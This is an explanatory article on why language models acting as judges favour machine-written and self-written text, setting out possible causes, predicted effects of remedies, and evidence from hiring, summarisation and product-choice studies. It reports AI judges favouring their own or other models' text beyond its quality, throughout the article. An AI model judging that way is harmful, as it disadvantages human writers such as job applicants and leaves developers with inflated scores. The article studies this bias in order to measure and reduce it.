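# Which remedies reduce language models' preference for machine-written text, and how the answer depends on the cause

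## What does it mean for a language model to favor machine-written text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assess text as well as write it. Employers use them to screen résumés, some conferences and journals are testing them in peer review, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers. In these roles, a model often picks text written by a language model over text written by a person, and sometimes picks its own text over another model's. An applicant who wrote a résumé unaided could therefore lose to an equally qualified one who used a chatbot, and a developer who uses a model as a grader could rank that model too high. Researchers have proposed several remedies but disagree about the cause, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

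### How a model serves as a judge

Using a language model to assess text is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, after the 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The assessing model is called the judge, and the texts it assesses are called candidates. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and Zheng and colleagues found that a strong model agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also described flaws that later work has studied, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a tendency for judges to favor their own answers.

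A judge can work in several formats. In pairwise choice, which most studies of favoritism use, it picks the better of two candidates. In numeric scoring, it gives each candidate a number on a scale such as 1 to 10. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model scored human-written and machine-written stories on 11 dimensions of creativity without being told who wrote them. Its scores differed from those of human raters on all 11 dimensions and leaned toward the machine-written stories. On some dimensions, every machine-written story got the same score, even though several models had written them.

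A third format breaks quality into criteria (is the answer accurate? is it complete?), has the judge answer yes or no to each, and adds up the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested a similar format on eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They asked which of two answers was better on each of six criteria and averaged the results. Splitting up the question made little difference by itself, at least for susceptibility to irrelevant cues such as an emotional tone or a claimed majority opinion. Each model's average susceptibility to these cues differed by at most 4.1 percentage points between this format and two that asked a single overall question.

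In pairwise comparisons, many judges lean toward whichever text comes first, or whichever comes last, almost regardless of what the two texts contain. If a researcher always put the machine's text first, a judge that tends to choose the first text would seem to favor machine-written text. The usual safeguard is to show every pair twice, once in each order. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible outcomes when one text is human and the other machine-written: the judge picks the human text both times, the machine text both times, the first text both times or the last text both times. The paper counts picking the same position twice as a tie, because it doesn't show a preference for either text. Other researchers average the two verdicts, or show each pair once in a random order so that the effect of position evens out over many pairs.

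Verdicts that change with the order also tend to be less accurate. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it changed, which is about chance.

Newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers, though the improvement is uneven. Lukassen and colleagues found that, beyond the changes that come from asking again, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. All eight typed decision models were still influenced by the order, although every prompt told them to ignore it. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries, and in 794 of these it picked the second text both times. Showing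 each pair in both orders is still worthwhile.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"The model prefers AI text" can describe results from three different experiments, in which the model compares its own text with a person's, its own text with another model's, or another model's text with a person's.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, made two of these comparisons on the same material. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots became widespread, had models write a new summary paragraph for each, and asked models to choose between versions. Eight of nine models favored their own summaries over the human ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points. (A 98-point gap means the model chose its own version about 99 times in 100.) The results were less consistent when the alternative came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text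 over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28, while GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's text over its own by 39.

Fang and colleagues collected more than 94,000 verdicts from nine small language models, which compared human summaries of news and how-to articles with summaries by other models. All the summaries were roughly 100 words long. The judges rarely chose the human summary. Their preference for the machine summary was strongest when it shared few phrases with the human one, and they also favored summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, far smaller than most of the judges. Fang and colleagues had no human verdicts on the same pairs, so their data cannot show how much of this preference was due to the machine summaries being better.

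A language model judge that picks its own summary over a person's may be favoring its own writing or machine-written text in general, and this comparison alone cannot show which. Machine-text favoritism means choosing machine-written text more often than its quality warrants, whichever model wrote it. Self-preference is the narrower tendency to favor text by the judge's own model more than that text's quality warrants.

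### Perplexity

If judges like the prose of models in general, that prose presumably has some property that human prose has less of. One measurable possibility is predictability. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it can do this for text that somebody else wrote. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number for the whole text. In the definition that Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives, it is the exponential of minus the mean log-probability per token:

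$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, with a mean of −1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value, so lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

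Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can be predictable to one judge and surprising to another. Sebastian Raschka cautions that perplexity values are generally not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, and that low perplexity does not show that a text is correct. Low perplexity may still affect a judge's ratings. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

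### The experiment of Laurito and colleagues

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) is the main demonstration that models favor machine-written text in general. The researchers gathered human-written descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote competing versions.

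The writing models were given different inputs for products, papers and films. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model got that list and the product's title. For papers, it got the full text without the abstract, along with a target length, because otherwise the machine abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it got only the title and year. The human and machine descriptions of a product therefore differed mainly in wording, whereas two summaries of a film could also differ in content.

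The same five models then acted as choosers, each comparing the human version with the text from all five models, in both orders. The prompts were about the thing described, never the prose. A model had to recommend a product to a client, pick a paper for a literature review or choose a film to buy. The product prompt, printed in the study's preprint, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), required a choice even if the options were more or less functionally identical. Since both descriptions were of the same product, a steady preference for one could only come from the description.

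Some preference for the machine-written version might be reasonable if that version was better. For the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Laurito and colleagues checked this by having research assistants make the same choices without knowing which versions were machine-written. They defined bias as the amount by which the models' preference for machine text exceeded the research assistants' preference for it.

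| Share choosing the machine-written version | People | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, text by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products, text by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts, text by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Paper abstracts, text by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films, text by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films, text by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Product listings give by far the strongest result: people disliked the machine-written versions, but all five models favored them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the counts to test whether each model also had an additional preference for its own text. In those counts, the models chose GPT-4's product text between 77% and 95% of the time. The evidence from abstracts and films is weaker because people also leaned toward GPT-4's versions. Only the amount by which a model's preference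 exceeds people's counts as bias, and there was no such excess for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

The human figures are also uncertain. Only 13 assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and they could answer that they had no preference, whereas the prompts told the models to choose. Order effects, however, probably make the models' preference look smaller than it is. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film just as often. Laurito and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that takes the first option in 80% of cases regardless of content and picks machine text nine times in ten in the other 20%. When each pair is shown in both orders, the model picks machine text in half of the first group, or 40% of all choices, and the second group adds 18%. The total is only 58%, even though the model picks machine text 90% of the time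 when order doesn't determine its choice.

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected to the interpretation of these results. Yu pointed out that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may have responded to surface patterns of style without recognizing AI authorship. Yu also suspected that the texts differed in quality, since amateur or crowdsourced writing can be less polished than a model's, and asked for expert-written human texts and a wider range of human evaluators.

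In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that the human texts came from real product listings, published abstracts and Wikipedia, and that experts typically write the listings and abstracts. They had used human judges because the machine versions might communicate better. They partly conceded the point about style, but this does little to weaken their case, because a judge that treats a way of writing as evidence that the product is good makes a mistake whether or not it recognizes the author. They agreed that the human comparison needs larger and more diverse groups.

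The reply is most convincing for products, where people preferred the human listings, so better machine writing cannot easily explain the models' choices. For abstracts and films, the reply depends a good deal on the taste of six assistants, so Yu's concern about quality is only partly resolved.

The preference also does not appear everywhere. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models choosing between human and machine-written literary passages split almost evenly when they saw no labels, picking the machine's passage 49.7% of the time in one test. Labels shifted their choices toward the passage attributed to a human. The machine's share fell to 39.6% when its passage was labeled correctly and rose to 62.7% when researchers swapped the labels.

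### When a preference counts as a bias

If a machine-written résumé summary is clearer than the applicant's own, a language model that picks it is judging correctly. A model's raw preference for machine-written text can therefore reflect both the quality of the text and bias, meaning any preference that quality doesn't explain. Measuring that bias requires a standard of quality independent of the model, and researchers have used several.

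Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the larger models still favored their own summaries over human ones by 67 to 82 points, which means they chose their own roughly 84 to 91 times in 100 at equal measured quality. The adjustment removed much of the preference when the other summary came from another model. DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries fell from 69 points to 15.5 against Llama 3.3 70B, and from 28 to 12 against GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues then asked 18 people to pick the better summary in a sample of pairs. Three models still chose their own summaries over human ones that the annotators had judged better, but no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

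Each standard has gaps. Word counts and pronouns capture only part of what makes a summary good, and with three annotators per comparison, the human check could easily miss a modest effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a cheaper standard, with three other models as "gold" judges of quality. This can reveal a judge that rates its own text higher than its peers do. It is much less suited to detecting favoritism toward machine text, because if the gold judges also favor such text, they will score it as higher quality. Even when a judge clearly departs from a good standard, the cause may be plain error on a hard pair, and ruling that out takes further tests.

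There are five kinds of remedy, and each is based on an assumption about what causes the preference. Hiding authorship means removing names and labels, or telling the judge to disregard who wrote each candidate. Rewriting puts the candidates into different words, or into one common style, before the judge reads them. A perplexity correction estimates how much a candidate gains from being predictable to the judge and subtracts that amount from its score. A jury replaces the single judge with several models and combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote. Training or steering changes the judge itself, either by training it further on chosen examples or by adjusting its internal activity while it reads.

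## What could cause the preference, and what does each cause predict about each remedy?

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the preference: a visible authorship label, self-recognition, a style that models share and can easily predict, shared belief, and uncertainty about which text is better. These explanations lead to different predictions about which remedies should work, and simple arithmetic shows where those predictions differ.

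### Five candidate causes

An authorship label is a statement to the judge about who wrote a candidate. If a judge gives an answer 8 out of 10 when it is labelled "your own answer" and 7 when the same words are labelled as another model's, the label must explain the difference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested such labels without model names, because a name such as Claude or Gemini has a reputation that could change a score whether or not the judge is that model. Telling a model which model it is can have a similar effect. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, did this, sometimes falsely, and found that the models' preferences generally followed the assigned identity.

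Self-recognition could cause the preference even when the texts are unlabeled. A judge comparing two anonymous summaries could identify one as its own from the phrasing and pick it for that reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) propose this explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They define self-recognition and self-preference separately, because a model could favor its own texts without being able to tell that it wrote them. They use "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

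Shared style is wording and structure common to the output of many models. For example, a judge model might prefer a chatbot's product description to a shopkeeper's because the chatbot's sentences are easy for it to predict. It would rate any other chatbot's description almost as highly, because the preference doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Wataoka and Takahashi explain self-preference by the same mechanism, in which a model's own text does well because it usually has low perplexity for that model, meaning the model can predict it easily. Lehr and colleagues describe a version based on style itself, which doesn't vary with the model reading the text as perplexity does. In this version, a model rates a certain style as good and also writes in it, much as a person might imitate an admired author.

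Shared belief is agreement between a candidate's claims and what the judge would answer. For example, a judge that would have said the brother committed the murder picks the answer that names the brother, whoever wrote it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, introduced this explanation for judges that assess answers about long stories. It is the hardest of the five to call a bias, because a judge can only check an answer against what it takes to be true, and when it is right, the answer that agrees with it should win. Mahbub and Feng conclude that removing this preference completely would require separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs. They suggest trying instead to keep the judge from relying too heavily on its prior answer.

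Finally, the judge may be unsure. A judge that can't solve a math problem may also be unable to tell its own wrong solution from a correct one. If it guesses, it will pick its own half the time, which looks like favoritism if we only count how often it picks its own wrong solutions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answer than another model's equally wrong answer.

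### Quality plus one term per cause

These explanations fit into one equation. Let S be the judge's overall leaning toward a text t:

$$S_J(t) = Q(t) + L(t) + R(t) + F(t) + B(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Q is the quality of the text. L is the boost or penalty from a label, R is the boost from identifying the text as the judge's own, F is the boost from a familiar style or low perplexity, and B is the boost from agreement with the judge's beliefs. The last term, ε, is random error, which is larger when the judge is less sure. Judge J picks the text with the higher total, so only differences between the two texts affect its choice.

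Uncertainty is the odd one out, because it doesn't push toward any author. Its effect is easier to see with numbers. Let D be the difference between two texts in everything except error, and suppose the errors produce the usual S-shaped curve with width s:

$$P(\text{J picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D/s}}$$

Suppose J's own text is one point worse than the competing text and J has no bias, so L, R, F and B are zero. J picks its own text 12% of the time if its uncertainty is fairly low (s = 0.5) and 45% of the time if its uncertainty is very high (s = 5). Its apparent self-preference nearly quadruples even though all the bias terms stay at zero.

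Two published models have a similar structure. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, explain a judge's score by human ratings of the same text, plus a bonus for the judge's own texts and another for texts by models of the same family. In one of their examples, humans rate two texts equally, but the judge gives its own text 0.65 and the other 0.40, so the bonus is 0.25. Without the human ratings, a biased judge could look fair if its own texts were worse than the others, because the bonus can cancel the difference in quality.

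Żatuchin breaks down choices instead of scores. In that model, how often a judge picks machine text over human text depends on how attractive the writing model's text is to every judge, how much the judge favors machine text in general, and an own-model premium that applies only when the judge wrote the text. Both approaches can measure the extra credit a judge gives its own text, but not whether it comes from recognition, predictability or agreement, so each cause gets its own term here.

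Simply adding the effects together, though, ignores how hard each pair is to judge. On a hard pair, the judge may barely detect the difference in quality, so even a small label or style effect can decide the verdict. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly account for this by estimating how closely each judge's scores follow the human ratings.

### Judge J, model K and a human

Suppose judge J evaluates three texts, one written by J, one by model K and one by a human. The texts are equally good, have no labels and make the same claims. Quality, labels and beliefs therefore can't explain a preference among them, which leaves only recognition, familiarity and error. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

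Under pure self-recognition, J gives its own text a boost of 1 and the other two texts no boost. J therefore prefers its own text to K's and to the human's by 1 each, and has no preference between K's text and the human's.

If shared style were the only cause, J might give its own text a boost of 1, K's 0.8 and the human's 0. J would again favor its own text over the human's by 1, but it would also favor K's text over the human's by 0.8, and its own over K's by only 0.2.

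J's preference for its own text over the human's is the same in both cases, so we can tell the cases apart only by having J compare K's text with the human's, neither of which J wrote.

The other causes produce different patterns. If the texts disagreed about something, shared belief would lead J to favor the ones that agreed with its view, including any the human wrote. If J were unsure, it would split its choices about evenly on every pair, apart from any tendency to pick the first or second text. A label effect would depend entirely on how the texts were labeled.

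However, a model can mistake another model's text for its own. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that when all texts were cut to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from people's but could hardly tell it from other models'. If J mistakes K's text for its own 80% of the time, K's text gets an average recognition boost of 0.8, and self-recognition alone produces the pattern expected from shared style. Researchers who use the K-versus-human comparison should therefore also ask J whether it wrote K's text.

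The same problem affects studies of family preference. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own output, so correct self-recognition can't explain a preference for text by related models. But judges could still prefer that text because they mistake it for their own.

### What each remedy should do

The baseline for comparing the remedies is J's choice between its own text and the human's, where J favors its own by 1. We assume that a rewrite keeps the meaning and quality, and that J no longer recognizes its text once K has rewritten it. Real rewrites may violate either assumption.

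If K rewrites J's text, the gap should fall from 1 to 0 under pure self-recognition, but only to 0.8 under pure shared style, because K's prose is almost as familiar to J as its own. If K rewrites the human's text instead, the gap should stay at 1 under self-recognition, since J can still recognize its own text, but fall to 0.2 under shared style. If K rewrites both texts, the gap should fall to 0 under either cause. Rewriting both is therefore the most dependable way to remove the preference, but it doesn't help distinguish the two causes.

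None of these rewrites should affect a preference caused by shared belief, because they keep the claims. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers would look like the judge's work. If recognition or shared style caused the preference, this should have reduced it. Instead the preference grew, and they concluded that the judge was now choosing the answer it agreed with. They did not test the effect of rewriting both answers. Rewriting also does nothing about a preference caused by a label that stays attached to the text.

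Hiding the labels removes only the preference that the labels cause. It doesn't change a judge's preference for phrasing it recognizes as its own or for predictable prose, because both depend on the text itself.

If the cause is self-recognition alone, a third-party judge, which wrote none of the candidates, should show no preference unless it mistakes J's text for its own. If the cause is shared style, it should lean the same way as J. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) raises this concern about reserving one model for evaluation, since models' training data overlap and the bias may persist. How much persists depends on whether the text is predictable to models in general or mainly to J. If the cause is shared belief, the preference also persists wherever the new judge would have given the same answer as J. If the cause is J's uncertainty, a new judge helps only if it is better at the task.

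Another remedy is to have J vote on a jury with several models that wrote neither text. If the cause is purely self-recognition, the other models don't share J's bias and will usually outvote it. If the cause is shared style, all the jurors lean the same way, so the vote preserves the bias. If the cause is shared belief, the result depends on whether the jurors hold the same mistaken beliefs. A jury can also reduce errors from uncertainty, as long as its members don't all err on the same pairs.

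Wataoka and Takahashi suggest giving a juror less weight on texts that are very predictable to it. This should work when a text is predictable to that juror but not to the others. If the text is equally predictable to all the jurors, their weights shrink equally and the verdict stays the same.

Researchers could also train or steer J so that it can no longer recognize its own text. This sets R to zero without changing the text. As long as the intervention doesn't otherwise affect how J judges, it should remove a preference caused by self-recognition and have no effect on a preference with any other cause.

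A perplexity correction estimates how much J favors predictable text and subtracts that effect, which should work if predictability causes the preference. But J's own texts also tend to be the most predictable to J. If recognition is the real cause, a correction estimated from J's verdicts will partly attribute the effect of recognition to low perplexity, and it may shrink the preference even though perplexity isn't the cause. It could also penalize answers that J agrees with, since those are likely to be predictable to J too.

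The table lists these predictions, which follow from the additive model and are not experimental results. In every column but the last, the entries describe J's preference for its own text over an equally good human one. The last column is for uncertainty, which creates no such preference, so its entries describe how often J picks the worse text when the two differ in quality.

| Remedy (predicted effect) | Visible label | Self-recognition | Shared style or low perplexity | Shared belief | Uncertainty about quality |
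|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K rewrites J's text | No change | Disappears | Falls slightly | No change | No change |
| K rewrites the human's text | No change | No change | Falls sharply | No change | No change |
| K rewrites both | No change | Disappears | Disappears | No change | No change |
| Labels hidden | Disappears | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Third-party judge | Falls, though model names may still matter | Disappears | Mostly remains | Remains if the judges agree | Falls if the new judge is better |
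| Jury | Falls | Falls or disappears | Remains | Remains if jurors agree | Falls if jurors err on different pairs |
| J cannot recognize itself | No change | Disappears | No change | No change | No change |
| Perplexity correction | No change | May fall, for the wrong reason | Falls or disappears | May fall slightly | No change |

In real judges, the preference probably has several causes. Suppose recognition gives J's text a boost of 0.5, and familiarity gives 0.5 to J's text, 0.4 to K's and 0 to the human's. The gap between J's text and the human's again starts at 1. It falls to 0.4 if K rewrites J's text and to 0.6 if K rewrites the human's, so each rewrite looks partly effective.

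In general, rewriting the human's text reduces the gap by the amount that J prefers K's style to the human's. Rewriting J's text reduces it by

$$R_J + (F_J - F_K)$$

which is the recognition boost plus whatever extra familiarity J's own prose has for J. In the mixed example this is 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. It is also the own-model premium in this example, since it equals J's preference for its own text over K's equally good one. The two rewrites together can therefore separate a general liking for machine prose from the own-model premium. They can't split the premium itself into recognition and familiarity.

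### Why recognition and predictability overlap

That split is difficult because a model may recognize its own text by how predictable it is. Low perplexity could then raise the score directly, if J favors any text it finds predictable, or indirectly, if J classifies predictable text as its own and favors it for that reason. In both cases, researchers will find that J favors low-perplexity text and that J's own text has low perplexity.

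Panickssery and colleagues argue that if a model recognizes its own summaries by their length, then length is part of how recognition works rather than a competing explanation for the preference. A model might likewise recognize its own text by its perplexity, so a correlation between perplexity and preference can't rule out self-recognition.

Some evidence suggests that models react to their own text in more than one way. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and one another's answers, and measured the entropy of their predictions. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its predictions on a few next tokens. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. They traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was, and could raise or lower entropy by changing that signal.

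G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. The model was often right, but it relied on different internal activity, which compared the answer with what it had been about to write. This may explain why, in Ackerman and Panickssery's results, the smaller Llama model's statements about authorship correlated only weakly with perplexity (0.16 at most), even though it would have done better in most comparisons by relying on perplexity alone.

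G. and Lindsey propose that the automatic reaction and the explicit answer use separate mechanisms. If so, asking a judge "did you write this?" could miss a reaction that affects its scores. But they did not ask models to rate quality, so their experiments don't show which mechanism, if either, affects a verdict.

Recognition also overlaps with the other causes. A judge usually agrees with the answer it wrote, so authorship and agreement are hard to separate. Żatuchin makes this point about an earlier experiment in which models read passages they had written from their own knowledge. Mahbub and Feng separated the two by pairing the judge's chosen answer with the competitor's explanation, and the competitor's answer with the judge's explanation. If the judge then switches to the competitor's answer, it is giving more weight to the writing in the explanation than to whether the answer matches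 its own.

Perceived quality can also be confused with recognition. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) identifies a quality heuristic behind models' apparent ability to recognize their own text. If J claims to have written whichever text looks better, its claims of authorship will match its preferences, but only because the preferences produced the claims.

### Which remedies still tell them apart

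The most direct test changes J's judgement of authorship without changing the text, so perplexity can't change either. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama3-8b-Instruct's internal activity that could be used for this, because it tracks authorship. Adding it while the model reads a text makes the model more likely to say it wrote the text, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to deny writing it. If J stops favoring its own text once it denies writing it, familiarity was causing the preference by leading J to judge the text as its own. If the preference stays, familiarity was causing it directly, and training J not to recognize its own text wouldn't reduce it.

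Such a test needs a control, because steering might change more than recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery applied the same direction to an unrelated yes-or-no task. At the layer they mainly used, adding it had no effect, but subtracting it strongly had a modest effect. The remedy requires subtraction, so researchers would have to check that it doesn't also lower J's scores for texts that J never claimed.

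False labels also leave the text unchanged. If J scores a human's text higher when it is labeled as J's own, then the label is enough to raise the score, but this doesn't show that J concludes that it wrote a text when there is no label.

The opposite approach is to hold the authorship judgement steady and vary predictability. This test would use texts by K, other models and people, matched for quality and limited to those J labels as not its own. If familiarity affects preference directly, J should still favor the more predictable texts. If familiarity matters only because it leads J to judge a text its own, predictability should make no difference, at least as far as J's labels capture what it recognizes.

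*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this kind of test. It groups outputs by perplexity and, separately, groups each judge's own outputs by whether the judge recognized them as its own. Some self-preference remained among the most predictable outputs (those with the lowest perplexity), and it was stronger for outputs the judge recognized. But the recognized outputs may also have been more predictable, and grouping by both at once would control for that.

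The remaining remedies can't distinguish between the two explanations. Hiding labels affects neither. Replacing J with a third-party judge removes both J's recognition of its own prose and its special familiarity with it, and so does having K rewrite J's text. Either change may be a good remedy for the own-model premium, but its success wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

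## Which cause does the evidence support?

Laurito and colleagues had models judge their own text and the other four models' text against human text, so the results can distinguish a shared preference for machine-written text from a preference for a model's own. If the preference is shared, a model should choose the other models' text over human text about as often as it chooses its own over human text.

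### Own text or a shared taste?

Żatuchin rebuilt the results from counts in the study's public repository, which hold 21,828 valid choices. Products, abstracts and films each get a table with five rows for the writing models and five columns for the judges. A cell gives the share of choices in which one judge picked one writer's text over the human text. Żatuchin's model splits each cell into parts:

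$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

y_ij is the share for writer i and judge j, μ is the overall average, a_i is the appeal of writer i's text to all the judges, and b_j is judge j's general leaning toward machine text. The bracket equals 1 when the judge assesses its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. e_ij is the part the other terms don't explain.

Suppose model A picks its own text over the human text 90% of the time and picks model B's text over the human text 64% of the time, while B picks A's text 88% of the time and its own 62%. Both judges favor A's text by 26 points, so A's higher rate for its own text does not indicate self-preference. The two own-text cells average 76%, and so do the other two, so the premium is zero. In the full tables, the premium γ is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty.

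Some premium can arise by chance. To find out how much, Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as each writer's own model and recalculated γ each time. With five judges, there are 120 possible labelings, including the true one. If models favor their own prose, the true labeling should give a larger premium than almost all the false ones. The p-value is the share of all labelings that give a premium at least as large as the true one does.

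| Items | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium (γ) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three together | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The shared preference is far larger. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, which is 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

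A result like this could also mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Żatuchin checked by adding artificial premiums to simulated data and rerunning the test. With the three tables pooled, the test detected a premium of 0.034 in 80% of simulations and one of 0.05 in 97%. A premium of five points or more is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the test could easily have missed one of two or three points.

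The evidence is least conclusive for films. Their premium is the largest, and on films alone the test could reliably detect only a premium of about 8.5 points or more. The data are also noisy, partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to give a valid answer. In three runs of the same comparison, it chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. A conventional regression that treats every choice as independent finds a highly significant premium across the three tables, but Żatuchin rejects that result because the cells vary about four times as much as independent choices would. All the choices in a cell involve the same two models, so anything peculiar to that pairing affects them all.

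Order effects can also distort individual results. Llama 3.1 70B's choice changed with the order of the texts for 72% of its own product descriptions but only 26% of the other models', which made it appear to disfavor its own text by about 20 points. Among products where it chose the same text in both orders, it favored its own by 2 points. Żatuchin could make this check for only four of the fifteen rows, but in those four, order effects were on average about as strong for a judge's own text as for other text.

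The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model might favor its own prose more. Żatuchin also runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to that business, since one text can appeal to every system if they share a taste. The counts are public, though, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues supports the same conclusion with six open models that wrote none of the texts they judged. Five of them chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 83–95% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 itself. The smallest, Qwen1.5 4B, did so 53% of the time. The preference remained when the writing prompt did not ask for a description attractive to buyers, so a sales pitch cannot easily explain it.

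Different models also prefer similar pages when they power AI search engines. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built engines on Gemini, GPT and Claude models. Each engine answered questions from five web pages, and the researchers measured how much of the answer drew on each page. A language model then compared the most-used and least-used pages and condensed the differences into rules, such as covering all the key aspects of a topic. Any two engines shared between 79% and 84% of their rules. Pages rewritten to follow Gemini's rules also became more prominent in the other two engines' answers, although each engine's own rules worked best.

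The rules differed more between subjects than between engines. For Gemini, the rules for shopping questions overlapped only 35–40% with those for general questions. Many of the rules describe useful content, which any good judge might reward. Wu and colleagues did not compare human pages with machine-written ones, so their results support a shared taste but don't show that it is a bias.

### A larger own-model effect in question answering

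An earlier experiment found clearer evidence that models especially favor their own text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 factual questions with two background passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. The relevant questions are those the models answered correctly with the Wikipedia passage alone but incorrectly with the model-written passage alone. When the models saw both passages and had written the second themselves, they got at most 22% of these questions right.

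Tan and colleagues scored this preference from −1, when the model always follows Wikipedia, to +1, when it always follows the machine-written passage. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to their four-by-four table and found a premium of +0.148, the highest of the 24 possible relabelings (p = 0.042). This scale is twice as long as a 0% to 100% scale, so the premium corresponds to about 7 percentage points, still well above the 1.9 points in the choices between products, papers and films.

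Żatuchin attributes the preference to shared belief, since a model's own passage restates the model's existing beliefs. This explanation doesn't apply to the product descriptions, because both versions draw on the same facts.

However, Tan and colleagues had already tested a version of this explanation. They asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B the questions without passages, and kept only the questions where the model's direct answer differed from the answers in both passages. The preference for machine-written passages hardly changed. The own-model premium, calculated from their figures for these two models, went from 0.13 to about 0.12 on one set of questions and stayed at 0.11 on the other. Shared belief therefore seems to explain less of the premium than Żatuchin suggests. It may still explain some, since a model that writes a passage supporting one answer but gives another when asked directly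 probably rates both as plausible.

Part of the premium may apply to text from any model in the same family. Llama 2 7B relied most heavily on passages by the larger Llama 2 13B. When Żatuchin added a separate term for related models, it came to 0.163, compared with 0.203 for a model's own text. With only two families, chance could easily produce a family effect of that size (p = 0.17).

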